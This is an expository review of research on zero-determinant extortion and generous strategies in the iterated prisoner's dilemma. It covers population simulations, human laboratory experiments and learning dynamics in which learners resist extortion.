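When only always defect and win-stay, lose-shift were available, the population spent most of its time defecting. Against a defector, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round and so loses half a point per round on average. It does better than defection only once it makes up about half the population. Adding an extortioner with χ = 2 made win-stay, lose-shift the most common strategy in large enough populations. An extortioner among defectors earns 0, as they do, so extortion can become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can then take over, because it earns about 0.42 from an extortioner, while extortioners earn 0 from each other. Tit for tat also helped win-stay, lose-shift spread in this way, and was slightly more effective than the extortioner.

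The same sequence is possible with the strategies in the table above. A rare generous player among defectors earns only 0.69 and dies out. If extortioners drift to more than 8/21 of the population (about 38 per cent), a rare generous player earns more than 1 and starts to spread. Hilbe and colleagues note that the success of win-stay, lose-shift depends on 2R being greater than T + P. The two are equal with the conventional payoffs, so win-stay, lose-shift would be a less secure end point there than in their main model.

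In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen tested the role of extortion more directly by running simulations that excluded every mutant close to an extortionate strategy. This lowered the average payoff at every population size they tried, even though extortioners earn as little from each other as any strategy can. Large populations almost never reached cooperation. The simulations allowed only small mutations and only strategies that enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Under those restrictions, a population of defectors has few ways to leave defection except through extortion.

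The cooperation that follows isn't permanent either. Full cooperators earn the same as generous players in a generous population, so their numbers can grow by chance. With the payoffs in the table, once they exceed about 28 per cent of the population, players who always defect earn more than 3 and can invade. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes a cycle in which extortion leads a population from selfishness to generosity, and unconditional cooperation leads it back. Larger populations spend more of their time cooperating.

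### Why generous strategies last

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which ZD strategies could resist every possible mutant. In a finite population of N players, a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over by chance with probability 1/N. They called a resident strategy *robust* if no mutant is more likely than this to take over. They assumed *weak selection*, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on who copies whom.

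Stewart and Plotkin proved that a ZD strategy is robust exactly when it is generous and its factor is not too large. In Press and Dyson's notation, where the factor is the inverse of Stewart and Plotkin's, it can be at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) for a population of size N. This limit is 1.95 for a population of 59 and approaches 2 as the population grows.

The limit is 2 because, under weak selection in a large population, a mutant's chance of takeover exceeds 1/N if it does better than the residents when it makes up a third of the population. Suppose mutants earn R from each other but fall short of R by L points against a generous resident with factor k, who falls short by kL points in the same match. Mutants meet residents in two thirds of their matches, so they fall short by 2L/3 on average, while residents meet mutants in one third of theirs and fall short by kL/3. The residents stay ahead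 only if k is less than 2.

The generous strategy in the table has a factor of 3, so it resists extortioners but isn't robust against every mutant. A mutant with enough memory could recognise its own kind, cooperate with it and defect against everyone else. If such mutants made up a third of the population, they would average 2.49 points and the generous players 2.23. With a factor of 1.5, the generous players would average 2.29 and the mutants 2.05. Stewart and Plotkin's proof covers mutants with any length of memory, because it assumes only that no strategy can earn more than R against itself.

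Stewart and Plotkin also proved that, in populations of more than two, selection favours the replacement of any ZD strategy that doesn't fully cooperate with itself, including extortion, by some robust generous one. In simulations limited to ZD strategies, 1,000 populations of 100 players started with extortion and moved on average towards generosity. They then allowed any memory-one strategy and ran the simulations until ten million mutants had taken over. Except in very small populations, the players spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance.

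Generosity spreads even though a generous player never scores more than its partner. A generous player loses heavily only to partners that defect, and those partners do badly against each other. Generous players get the full 3 points from each other, and they meet each other more often as they spread.

Hilbe and colleagues had found that strategies similar to win-stay, lose-shift did best, while Stewart and Plotkin showed that some mutants could displace it. Whether win-stay, lose-shift does better than those mutants depends on population size, the mutation rate and the other strategies available. Both groups found that extortion does badly in large populations.

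### Small populations and fixed neighbours

Players don't play against themselves, which matters in a small population. A lone extortioner among four generous players meets only generous players, while each of them meets three other generous players and the extortioner. In a population of N players divided between the two factor-3 strategies, the generous player's average exceeds the extortioner's by (N/2 − 2)/(N − 1), however many there are of each. Generous players therefore score higher in a population of five or more, the two strategies tie in a population of four, and extortioners score higher in a smaller one. If both strategies have factor χ, the threshold is N = 1 + χ, so a greedier extortioner can at least match generous players in a larger population. Hilbe and colleagues give the same threshold for win-stay, lose-shift against extortion.

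Their example uses χ = 100, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. In an infinite population where 40 per cent play win-stay, lose-shift and the rest extort, the win-stay, lose-shift players average 0.81 and the extortioners 0.45. In a population of five with the same proportions, the extortioners do better, averaging 0.57 against 0.51. When Hilbe and colleagues let random memory-one mutants compete, selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, the smallest being the two-player match that Press and Dyson studied. With these settings, the advantage was gone above about ten players.

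All these models assume that any two players are equally likely to meet. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, placed players on networks, where they meet only their neighbours. When players copied more successful neighbours, extortion again failed to survive, whatever the payoffs. Under *myopic updating*, players instead switch to a strategy that would give them a higher payoff against their current neighbours, even if none of them uses it. Extortion could then coexist with always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift, provided that the temptation to defect was large enough or some players had many more neighbours than others.

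Extortion depends on partners who respond to their own incentives, as naive learners do. A myopic player surrounded by extortioners can find that cooperating gives the highest payoff and start to cooperate. But a player who copies success sees that a neighboring extortioner gets a higher payoff and may start to extort as well, so imitation tends to turn the partners that extortion needs into competitors.

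### Two populations that evolve at different speeds

Extortioners don't need a tag to avoid each other if they belong to one population and their partners to another. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the symbionts that live inside them, and suggested buyers and sellers or rulers and subjects as other examples. Hosts play only against symbionts, so a successful host strategy can spread among hosts without ever playing against itself.

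This separation isn't enough for extortion to last. Once an extortionate host has made its symbionts cooperate, it can earn even more by always defecting. The symbionts would then do better by defecting too, and cooperation would collapse.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts with 20 symbionts each, again with b = 3 and c = 1. All of them began by cooperating unconditionally. When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same rate, both moved towards always defecting, and neither side extorted the other. In a second simulation, the symbionts evolved 200 times as fast as the hosts. The symbionts gained at first by quickly evolving to exploit their cooperative hosts. Over the following generations, the hosts evolved extortionate strategies, and cooperation became the symbionts' best reply. By the end, the hosts scored more than 2 points, the payoff for mutual cooperation, while the symbionts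 averaged close to 0, the payoff for mutual defection. The hosts' gain was more than ten times the symbionts'.

These figures are close to what a fixed extortionate strategy would produce. By Hilbe and colleagues' payoff formulas, an extortioner with χ = 10 earns 2.58 points against a full cooperator in this game, while the cooperator earns 0.26. The published result rests on two runs that they describe as typical, so it shows that extortion can evolve this way but gives little evidence of how often it would. Their 2012 preprint reports a similar outcome with 80 hosts, 25 symbionts per host and a rate ratio of 500, where the hosts took more than 90 per cent of the gains.

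Biologists call the advantage of evolving more slowly the *Red King effect*, in contrast to the *Red Queen effect*, in which species have to keep evolving just to hold their place. Slow evolution helps the hosts because it works as a commitment to their current strategy. Around 200 generations of symbionts pass in one generation of hosts, so the symbionts adapt to a partner that hardly changes. Selection raises the symbionts' payoff against the current hosts, just as a naive learner improves against a partner it assumes is fixed.

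The hosts are in the position of a shaper, though they don't have to understand or plan this. A host collects most of its lifetime payoff after its symbionts have adapted to it, so selection favours host strategies that lead symbionts to behave in ways that benefit the host. A mutant host that always defects does well only until its symbionts stop cooperating, which can happen long before it reproduces. When both sides evolve at the same speed, the defecting host can leave offspring before its symbionts have responded.

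## 2014 to 2021: How people respond to extortion in the laboratory

Unlike the learners and populations in these models, people can decide that an extortioner's terms are unfair and reject them. Press and Dyson expected some players to do this. Experimenters began to test it in 2013, first by having students play against computer programs that follow ZD strategies, and later by letting people extort each other.

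### Sixty rounds against an unknown opponent

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) describes what seems to be the first such experiment. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a program. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.00 euros, which are the conventional 5, 3, 1 and 0 points at ten cents a point. The students didn't know how long the game would last or what they were playing against. Six of them sat in the room at a time, separated by partitions, so many probably thought they were playing one another.

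The program followed one of four ZD strategies, two extortionate and two generous. The extortion factors follow from the published probabilities. Both extortionate programs always defect after a round in which they alone cooperated, so p₂ = 0. On the conventional payoffs p₂ = 1 − φ(4χ + 1), which means that φ = 1/(4χ + 1), and the formulas for p₁ and p₃ become

p₁ = (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1) and p₃ = (χ + 4)/(4χ + 1).

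With χ = 3 these are 9/13 and 7/13, or 0.692 and 0.538. With χ = 1.5 they are 6/7 and 11/14, or 0.857 and 0.786. These values match the two extortionate programs. A similar calculation gives factors of 1.5 and 3 for the generous programs.

The table shows average earnings in cents per round. The probabilities are in the usual order: after mutual cooperation, after only the program cooperated, after only the subject cooperated, and after mutual defection.

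| Program | Subjects | Chance of cooperating next | Factor | Program earned | Subject earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 0.692, 0, 0.538, 0 | 3 | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 0.857, 0, 0.786, 0 | 1.5 | 20.8 | about 17 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 1, 0.077, 1, 0.154 | 1.5 | 23.5 | about 26 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 1, 0.182, 1, 0.364 | 3 | 23.7 | 28.0 |

The two approximate figures are what the enforced relation between the payoffs implies, given the program's earnings.

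Both extortioners earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortioners. The strong extortioner would have earned 37.3 cents a round against a subject who always cooperated. It earned 19.2 cents, so it gained about a third of what it could have above the ten cents a round from mutual defection.

The extortioners did badly because people cooperated with them in only 34.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 67.7 per cent for the generous programs. The gap widened during play, as cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76.0 per cent in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortioners rose from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent, which could easily be chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the subjects playing against extortioners never cooperated, and fewer than 14 per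 cent always did. Among those playing against generous programs, one in 30 never cooperated, and more than 63 per cent always did.

### What a refusal costs each side

A subject earns the most against any of the four programs by always cooperating. The next table compares the earnings from always cooperating and never cooperating, in cents per round over a long match. The figures are calculated from the programs' probabilities, not from the subjects' play.

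| Program | Subject always cooperates | Subject never cooperates | Refusal costs the subject | Refusal costs the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 19.1 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 27.3 |
| Mild extortion | 25.4 | 10.0 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Mild generosity | 30.0 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 21.4 |
| Strong generosity | 30.0 | 22.3 | 7.7 | 23.1 |

Over 60 rounds, refusing to cooperate with the strong extortioner at all costs a subject about 5.45 euros and the extortioner about 16.36. The ratio was similar in the subjects' actual play. Hilbe and colleagues found that a subject who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the strong extortioner 2.9 cents, about 2.6 times as much. They point out that this is close to the usual ratio in experiments where people can pay to fine each other, and they regard withheld cooperation as a form of costly punishment. Such punishment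 would be hard to detect in a game between two people, because an observer who doesn't know the partner's strategy can't tell whether defecting against it is a sacrifice or the best reply.

Subjects had slightly more to gain by cooperating with the extortioner than with the generous program of the same factor, 9.1 cents against 7.7 at one factor and 15.4 against 14.3 at the other, so money alone doesn't explain why they cooperated with it half as often. Subjects who faced the strong extortioner still earned 2.8 cents a round more than they would have under permanent mutual defection. None of these programs changed its strategy in response to the subject, so the experiment tests only the milder of the two ways to exploit a learner.

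### When people know they are playing a machine

Two years later, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reported the opposite result. They suspected that 60 rounds had been too few for people to work out a strategy that acts partly at random, and that people might treat a machine differently from a person. So they varied the number of rounds and what subjects knew about their opponent.

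| | Hilbe and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 60 | 60 or 500 |
| What subjects knew of the opponent | Nothing | That it was a fixed computer program, or only that it was a fixed opponent |
| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.00 euros | 5, 3, 1, 0 points, exchanged for cash |
| Extortion factor | 3 and 1.5 | 3 |
| Subjects per condition | 14 or 16 | 32 |
| Place | Kiel and Hamburg | Hangzhou |

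The payoffs have the same proportions and the strong strategies are identical, so neither can explain the reversal. Location doesn't explain it either, because when Wang and colleagues ran 60 rounds without disclosure, generosity earned more than extortion, as it had in Germany. The reversal required both a longer game and disclosure. With 60 rounds and disclosure, the two programs' scores did not differ significantly, and with 500 rounds and no disclosure, generosity won even more clearly than it had in 60. With both 500 rounds and disclosure, extortion averaged 2.94 points a round and generosity 2.26.

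In that condition people cooperated about as often with the extortioner (68 per cent) as with the generous program (65 per cent). Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same condition, gives the subjects' scores as 1.70 against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program.

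Although the extortioner won, its average over the whole match was slightly below 3, the payoff for steady mutual cooperation. Only half of the 32 extortioners exceeded that figure, although the average reached 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. The generous program also did a little worse than it had in Germany, where it earned the equivalent of 2.37 points. Someone who never cooperates with it still averages 2.23 points and leaves it with 0.69, so it does badly when partners hold back. Extortion therefore beat a very forgiving strategy. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it would also beat a stricter one, such as tit for tat.

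De Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, used the same strong strategies in a much shorter game of 20 rounds. They recruited 321 people online and told the subjects that their opponents were human. The payoffs were the conventional ones plus two points, which leaves the extortion factor at 3. The program also had an animated face, which in one version showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the subject, and in the other did the reverse.

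People cooperated more with the generous program when it showed the friendlier face, but the face made no detectable difference for the extortioner, whose partners stopped cooperating faster. People also rated the extortioner's expressions as less genuine, at 3.98 on a seven-point scale against 4.94 for the generous program. In each round, De Melo and Terada asked subjects how likely the other player was to cooperate in the next. People expected less cooperation from the extortioner, and this accounted for much of why they cooperated less with it.

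### People in the extortioner's seat

Unlike a program, a person who tries to extort might back down. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which 102 biology students in Kiel played 49 rounds in pairs, for the same sums as in 2014. In 15 pairs, neither player had an incentive to finish ahead. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player would receive an extra ten euros for finishing at least 10 per cent ahead of the partner, and both players knew this. In the remaining 18 pairs, either player could win the bonus.

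Winning the bonus more than doubled a typical player's earnings, which averaged 18.9 cents a round, or a little over nine euros for the match, in the pairs where only one player could win it. With no bonus, people cooperated in 55 per cent of rounds, and some played much like generous ZD strategists. With either kind of bonus, cooperation fell to 35 per cent. Ten of the 18 players singled out for the bonus won it. Their partners often defected, perhaps to get better terms, but the extortioners didn't concede them. In the pairs with one designated player, nearly all the extortioners reciprocated cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30.

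Without the ten euros, these extortioners earned less than the generous players, who had no bonus to compete for, so extortion paid only because someone outside the game rewarded finishing ahead. The label "extortioner" is also loose, and the experimenters acknowledge that the behaviour was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. They picked out players who had finished at least 10 per cent ahead and whose partners had not earned less in the stretch where they cooperated most, then tested whether these players' payoffs looked like extortion. Selecting players this way made the test easier to pass.

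Wang and colleagues remark that people facing a committed extortioner can't avoid extortion unless they can leave the game. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) gave only one side the power to end the relationship. In each group, a central player played separate dilemmas against two partners for 60 rounds. In 29 groups, a third partner waited without earning anything, and every ten rounds the central player could swap one of the two active partners for the waiting one. Another 17 groups had no substitute.

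In this experiment, a central player counted as an extortioner if they cooperated at least 10 per cent less than their partners and their most cooperative partner still earned more than their least cooperative one. One of the 17 central players without a substitute met both conditions, compared with 13 of the 29 who had a substitute available. Those 13 earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners earned 16.1, while the other 16 and their partners earned 22.1. Partners who resisted extortion earned less. An extortioner's least cooperative partner took home 4.59 euros on average, compared with 7.53 in groups without an extortioner, partly because extortioners made such partners sit out more rounds. Questionnaires afterwards suggested that many players who had lost their places regretted how they had played at the start.

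These extortioners were less rigid than the extortionate programs of 2014. They cooperated after about a fifth of their partners' defections, whereas the programs never did. They also cut their cooperation from 44 per cent in the first half of each ten-round block to 30 per cent in the second, when a decision about replacement was near. Their partners kept cooperating about as much as before.

### Extortion on the record

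*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* tests whether people can extort only when extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. The game was a *trust game* with simultaneous moves, a one-sided relative of the prisoner's dilemma in which only Player 2 gains by defecting when the other player cooperates. With the payoffs in this experiment, Player 1 does best to cooperate whenever the chance that Player 2 cooperates is above one in four. A Player 2 who cooperates three quarters of the time can therefore earn more than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 4, if Player 1 keeps cooperating.

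Players kept their roles but met a randomly drawn partner every round. In one condition, Player 1 saw only the partner's last move. Extortion isn't an equilibrium in that condition. If Player 1 cooperates even after seeing a defection, Player 2 may as well always defect. If Player 1 punishes defections firmly enough, Player 2 does better to cooperate every time. In the other condition, Player 1 saw how often the partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds, and could accept a partner who had cooperated three quarters of the time while refusing anyone who had cooperated less. Player 2 then had a reputation to protect, and extortion could be an equilibrium.

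None of the 27 people who played as Player 2 in the first condition averaged more than 4. Many people in that condition tried to extort but failed. In the second condition, 10 of 29 averaged more than 4 when they chose their moves round by round, and 17 of 29 did when they submitted a strategy in advance.

Among people who could see a partner's full record and who followed a recognisable threshold for how often the partner had to cooperate, none insisted on full cooperation. About a fifth accepted a partner who cooperated only a quarter of the time, which earned them no more than mutual defection would have. They were more tolerant than people in ultimatum games, where rarely more than 10 per cent accept the worst offers.

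People also gave way when refusing put much more money at risk. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) used a game modelled on climate negotiations. In its basic version, six players with 40 euros each had ten rounds to pay a total of 120 euros into a common account. If they fell short, there was a 90 per cent chance that they would lose whatever they had kept. In another version, six representatives each played on behalf of three people, who between games could re-elect them or vote them out. After the first game, voters tended to keep the representatives who had contributed less.

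Across all versions, the players who paid at least their fair share covered the others' shortfall in 73 of 135 games. Groups met the target 40 per cent of the time in the first game and 67 per cent in the third, because the fair players increased their payments while the selfish ones hardly increased theirs. Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners and suggest that the higher stakes made people tolerate them. The arithmetic supports this, since a player who has 20 euros left and expects the group to fail without their help would keep only two euros on average by refusing, and so gains by paying anything up to 18 euros to reach the target. But this is true whether the others are holding out deliberately or are just stingy, so the game is weaker evidence about extortion as a strategy than the repeated dilemmas are.

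### Fairness, slow learning and hope

Hilbe and colleagues favour a concern for fairness as the explanation for why so many of their subjects turned down money in 2014. More than half of the subjects reported that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. The most profitable behaviour led to equal payoffs against a generous program, but to the most unequal payoffs against an extortioner.

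Subjects may not have needed to notice the inequality to cooperate less with extortioners. Hilbe and colleagues point out that no single move by an extortioner is obviously unfair, and the bias appears only over many rounds. Their subjects cooperated in 81.1 per cent of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22.0 per cent after it had defected. If every subject had followed these two probabilities against every program, the long-run cooperation rates would have been about 37 per cent with the extortioners and 63 per cent with the generous programs, close to the observed 34 and 68. The two probabilities come from the same data and already contain any difference between the treatments, so this calculation can't rule out a sense of fairness. It does suggest that a habit of reciprocating the program's moves, whatever its cause, would be enough to greatly reduce an extortioner's returns.

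Slow learning is the obvious alternative explanation. Xu and colleagues argue that cooperation takes so long to learn because defecting always earns more in the next round, whatever happened in the last one. After mutual cooperation, for example, the strong extortioner cooperates with probability 0.692, so a subject can expect 2.08 points from cooperating again and 3.77 from defecting. The benefit of cooperating comes a round later, when the subject can expect at least 1.61 points whatever they do, compared with at most 1 after defecting. In the long, disclosed game, cooperation kept rising for about half of the 500 rounds.

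Hilbe and colleagues doubt that slow learning can explain the gap between their treatments, since the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives. But the generous programs were easier to learn from. If a subject tries cooperating once after mutual defection, a generous program always cooperates in the next round. The strong extortioner does so with probability 7/13, so nearly half of these attempts appear to fail. The strong generous program also breaks out of mutual defection by itself 36 per cent of the time, which an extortioner never does. Slow learning may also explain why, in the short game, people who knew they were playing a machine still cooperated less with the extortioner than with the generous program. But more time did not help people who didn't know, since their cooperation with the extortioner fell over the course of the long game.

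The remaining explanation, from Press and Dyson, is that people refuse because they hope the other side will relent. Milinski (2021), in *Extortion a prosocial strategy*, notes that disciplining an opponent cannot bring later benefits in a one-shot ultimatum game but may do so in a repeated dilemma. Compared with giving in, a subject loses 9.1 cents a round by refusing the strong extortioner and gains 10.9 cents a round after winning fair terms. In a 60-round match, refusal therefore pays if it brings full mutual cooperation within the first 32 rounds. The subjects in 2014 had no way of knowing that the programs could not relent.

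The hope of better terms explains the effect of disclosure well, because bargaining with a fixed program is pointless. It explains the long, undisclosed game less well, because people who were only holding out for better terms should have given in at some point in 500 rounds. But some may never have learned what giving in would earn, since an extortioner answers mutual defection only with more defection.

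Disclosure changed both whether subjects believed the opponent was a person, which matters for fairness, and whether they believed it might change its behaviour, which matters for hope. An experimenter could separate these beliefs by telling some subjects that they faced a person bound to a fixed rule, and others that they faced a computer that adapts. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a person with a fixed strategy as they treat a computer. In the experiments with human extortioners, people gave way to partners who could replace them or who had a public record to keep up, which is some evidence that commitment matters even when the opponent is known to be human. But players whose partners stood to win a ten-euro bonus, and who had good reason to expect those partners to be stubborn, still defected in 62 per cent of rounds.

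## 2014 to 2026: Learners and strategies that resist extortion

A learner that pursues only its own payoff ends up cooperating with a fixed extortioner, but few of the people Hilbe and colleagues tested in 2014 did. If the extortioner never changes, refusing to cooperate only lowers the learner's payoff. Theorists have since asked what happens when the extortioner also adjusts its demands, and whether a learner might do better by pursuing something other than its own payoff.

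### Making a larger demand pay less

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the usual set-up by fixing the victim's strategy and letting the extortioner adapt. They looked for memory-one strategies that meet two conditions against an extortioner, and called them *unbending*. First, the extortioner's average payoff must fall as its extortion factor χ rises. Second, neither player's payoff may depend on φ, which sets how readily the extortioner switches between cooperation and defection. Without the second condition, an extortioner might recover some of its losses by adjusting φ instead of lowering χ.

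A generous ZD strategy meets both conditions. Chen and Fu (2022), in *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, the preprint of the same work, give the example of a generous player with a factor of 2. On the conventional payoffs, the extortioner X and the generous player Y enforce

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1) and 3 − s_Y = 2(3 − s_X).

Both relations must hold, so

s_X = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1) and s_Y = (2χ + 1)/(2χ − 1).

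The table compares these payoffs with what X would get from a partner who always cooperates.

| χ | X's average against a full cooperator | X's average against the generous player | Generous player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |
| Limit as χ grows | 4.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

X gains by demanding more from the full cooperator, but does best against the generous player at χ = 1, where both get 3. Switching from extortion to permanent defection doesn't help X either, since it earns only 1.89 against the generous player.

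The unbending player loses more than the extortioner, X, does. At χ = 3, the unbending player earns 1.6 points less than it would under mutual cooperation, while X earns only 0.8 less. This kind of resistance works because X can raise its own payoff by demanding less, although X still earns more than the unbending player until χ falls to 1.

Chen and Fu found several other families of unbending strategies. One consists of ZD strategies whose baseline, the payoff at which both players do equally well, lies between P and R. Against these strategies, an extortioner that becomes fair gets the baseline rather than R. With a baseline of 1.5 points, for example, both players would get 1.5, which is fair but not much better than mutual defection. Another family includes (1, 0.522, 0, 0.121), a strategy that other researchers had found by computer search.

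Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only in games where T + S is less than 2P. On the conventional payoffs, an extortioner does better against it by demanding more, and its average rises from 2.00 as χ approaches 1 to 2.36 at χ = 3. But with payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (2, 1, 0, −3), one of Chen and Fu's examples, the χ = 3 extortioner averages −0.52 and win-stay, lose-shift averages −0.17. The extortioner still enforces its threefold relation, but because both players now score below P, the extortioner loses three times as much.

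### The extortioner has to learn

The argument depends on the extortioner responding to its own payoff. Chen and Fu model the extortioner as a learner that changes χ at a rate proportional to the slope of its payoff with respect to χ. This slope is negative, so χ falls towards 1. An extortioner that never updates χ continues to score 2.20 points, and the unbending player continues to score 1.40.

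Even an extortioner that learns may take a long time to become fair. Against the generous player above, the slope is −2/(2χ − 1)². It is −0.08 at χ = 3 but only about −0.006 at χ = 10, because an extortioner that already demands nearly everything gains little by demanding slightly less. Under Chen and Fu's learning equation, an extortioner starting at χ = 10 would take about 55 times as long as one starting at χ = 3.

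Tit for tat gives a learning extortioner no incentive to reduce χ gradually. The extortioner averages a payoff of 1 against it at every χ above 1, so reducing χ from 3 to 2 earns nothing, and its payoff rises only when χ reaches 1. A generous strategy rewards each small reduction, but lets the extortioner stay ahead until then.

In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu allowed the learner to abandon extortion altogether. They used the donation game, the version of the dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. The learner had two probabilities of cooperating, one after its partner cooperated and one after its partner defected. Unbending ZD strategies led it to full reciprocation from any starting point. Some strategies in the family that includes (1, 0.522, 0, 0.121) did so only from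 certain starting points.

With b = 4 and c = 1, one strategy with this weakness is (1, 0.75, 0, 0.3125). Suppose the learner never cooperates after a defection. If it returns cooperation more than one time in seven, it earns more by doing so more often and eventually reaches 3 points. Below that rate, small improvements lead it to always defect. It then earns 2.22, and the unbending player gets −0.56, which is worse than the zero it would get from mutual defection. Chen and Fu proved that, for this family of strategies, full reciprocation is always the learner's best outcome if b/c is at least the golden ratio, about 1.62. The example satisfies that condition, so a learner that improves in small steps can fail to reach full reciprocation even when it is the learner's best outcome.

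### A learner that also looks at its partner's payoff

An unbending player doesn't learn. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, asked whether a player that does learn could avoid bad outcomes by changing what it tries to improve. They compared two learning rules that search in the same way. At each step, the learner changes one of its cooperation probabilities by a random amount of up to 0.1 and compares the new strategy with its current one, assuming its partner's strategy stays the same.

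The *selfish* rule accepts the change if it raises the learner's own payoff. This is a naive learner that tries random changes instead of calculating a gradient. The alternative, *fairness-mediated team learning*, has two goals. With probability ω, it accepts the change only if it raises the two players' combined payoff. Otherwise, it accepts the change only if it brings their payoffs closer together. The probability is

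ω = exp(−(π_X − π_Y)²/2σ²),

where π_X and π_Y are the players' payoffs and σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, McAvoy and colleagues set σ to 0.1. A gap of 0.1 points then leaves a 61 per cent chance that the learner pursues the combined payoff, and a gap of 0.3 leaves about 1 per cent.

In 100,000 simulations starting from random strategies, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation about 6 per cent of the time and mostly ended in mutual defection. When one of them used the fairness-minded rule, most pairs ended up cooperating, even when both learners started by always defecting. Two selfish learners never left that state.

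The pair starts to escape mutual defection because their payoffs are equal there, so the fairness-minded learner seeks a higher combined payoff. It accepts changes that make it cooperate occasionally, even though they lower its own payoff. If its partner takes advantage, their payoffs become unequal and the learner turns to closing the gap. It can do this without abandoning cooperation by cooperating only under certain conditions. Once its strategy makes cooperation the partner's best reply, a selfish partner starts to cooperate too. The fairness-minded learner thus changes what its partner learns without modeling how the partner learns or planning the change.

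The learner needs to pursue both fairness and the combined payoff. When McAvoy and colleagues had it pursue only the combined payoff, it tended to cooperate unconditionally and a selfish partner exploited it. When it pursued only fairness, the payoffs were equal but low. Combining fairness with the learner's own payoff did about as badly as selfish learning, because the learner then had no incentive to start cooperating during mutual defection, which would initially lower its payoff.

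### Selection between learning rules

McAvoy and colleagues next let the two rules compete in a population. They calculated each rule's average payoff after a given number of learning steps and let the more successful rule spread. In the donation game, the outcome depended on how many steps learners had to adapt before selection acted on their payoffs. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning took over, because fairness-minded learners had lowered their own payoffs by cooperating early and had not yet benefited from it. With somewhat more steps, whichever rule was common enough at the start won. After about 60 steps, a few fairness-minded learners could invade a selfish population and drive the selfish rule to extinction.

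In every game studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much as its fairness-minded partner. Selfish learners still became less common because they do badly with each other, which is also why extortioners die out among generous players. The fairness-minded rule can invade from small numbers partly because it leads a selfish learner to cooperate, and so earns more from that learner than another selfish learner would.

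The result doesn't extend to every game. In the *hero game*, for example, both players benefit from choosing different actions but disagree about who should take which. Selfish learners already reach the highest combined payoff there, though they may share it unequally, so the fairness-minded rule has no advantage. McAvoy and colleagues chose σ separately for each game to suit the fairness-minded learner, although they report similar results with a single value of 0.25. The competition also had only two entrants, so it doesn't show whether the fairness-minded rule would survive against a shaper that had learned to exploit it.

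Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied a different feature of learning rules, which is how reliably a learner switches to whatever pays more. They call this its payoff sensitivity, β. A learner who compares its present payoff π with the payoff π′ of the alternative switches with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(π′ − π))).

At β = 0 the learner switches half the time, and at very high β it switches only if the alternative is better. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, which players meet repeatedly in the main model, the more sensitive learner (higher β) defects more often and earns more. Selection therefore often keeps raising sensitivity, and two highly sensitive learners end up defecting almost all the time. McAvoy and colleagues also found that selfish learners do badly together, but here selection makes learners more selfish in effect. A fairness-minded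 learner can make cooperation profitable for its partner by cooperating conditionally, but a learner that is merely noisier cannot.

Insensitivity can help a learner when one side has to yield. In a *snowdrift game*, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In one of Couto and colleagues' examples, the player who yields gets 0.1 and the other gets 1.5, while mutual defection gives both zero. A noisy learner with β = 2 that is getting 0.1 still switches to defection 45 per cent of the time, because it loses only 0.1 by switching. Its partner, with β = 16, responds quickly to the loss and is likely to yield. Once the noisy learner has the better position, it gives it up only 27 per cent of the time, because it would lose 0.5 by switching. Over many rounds, the noisy learner earns more than its partner.

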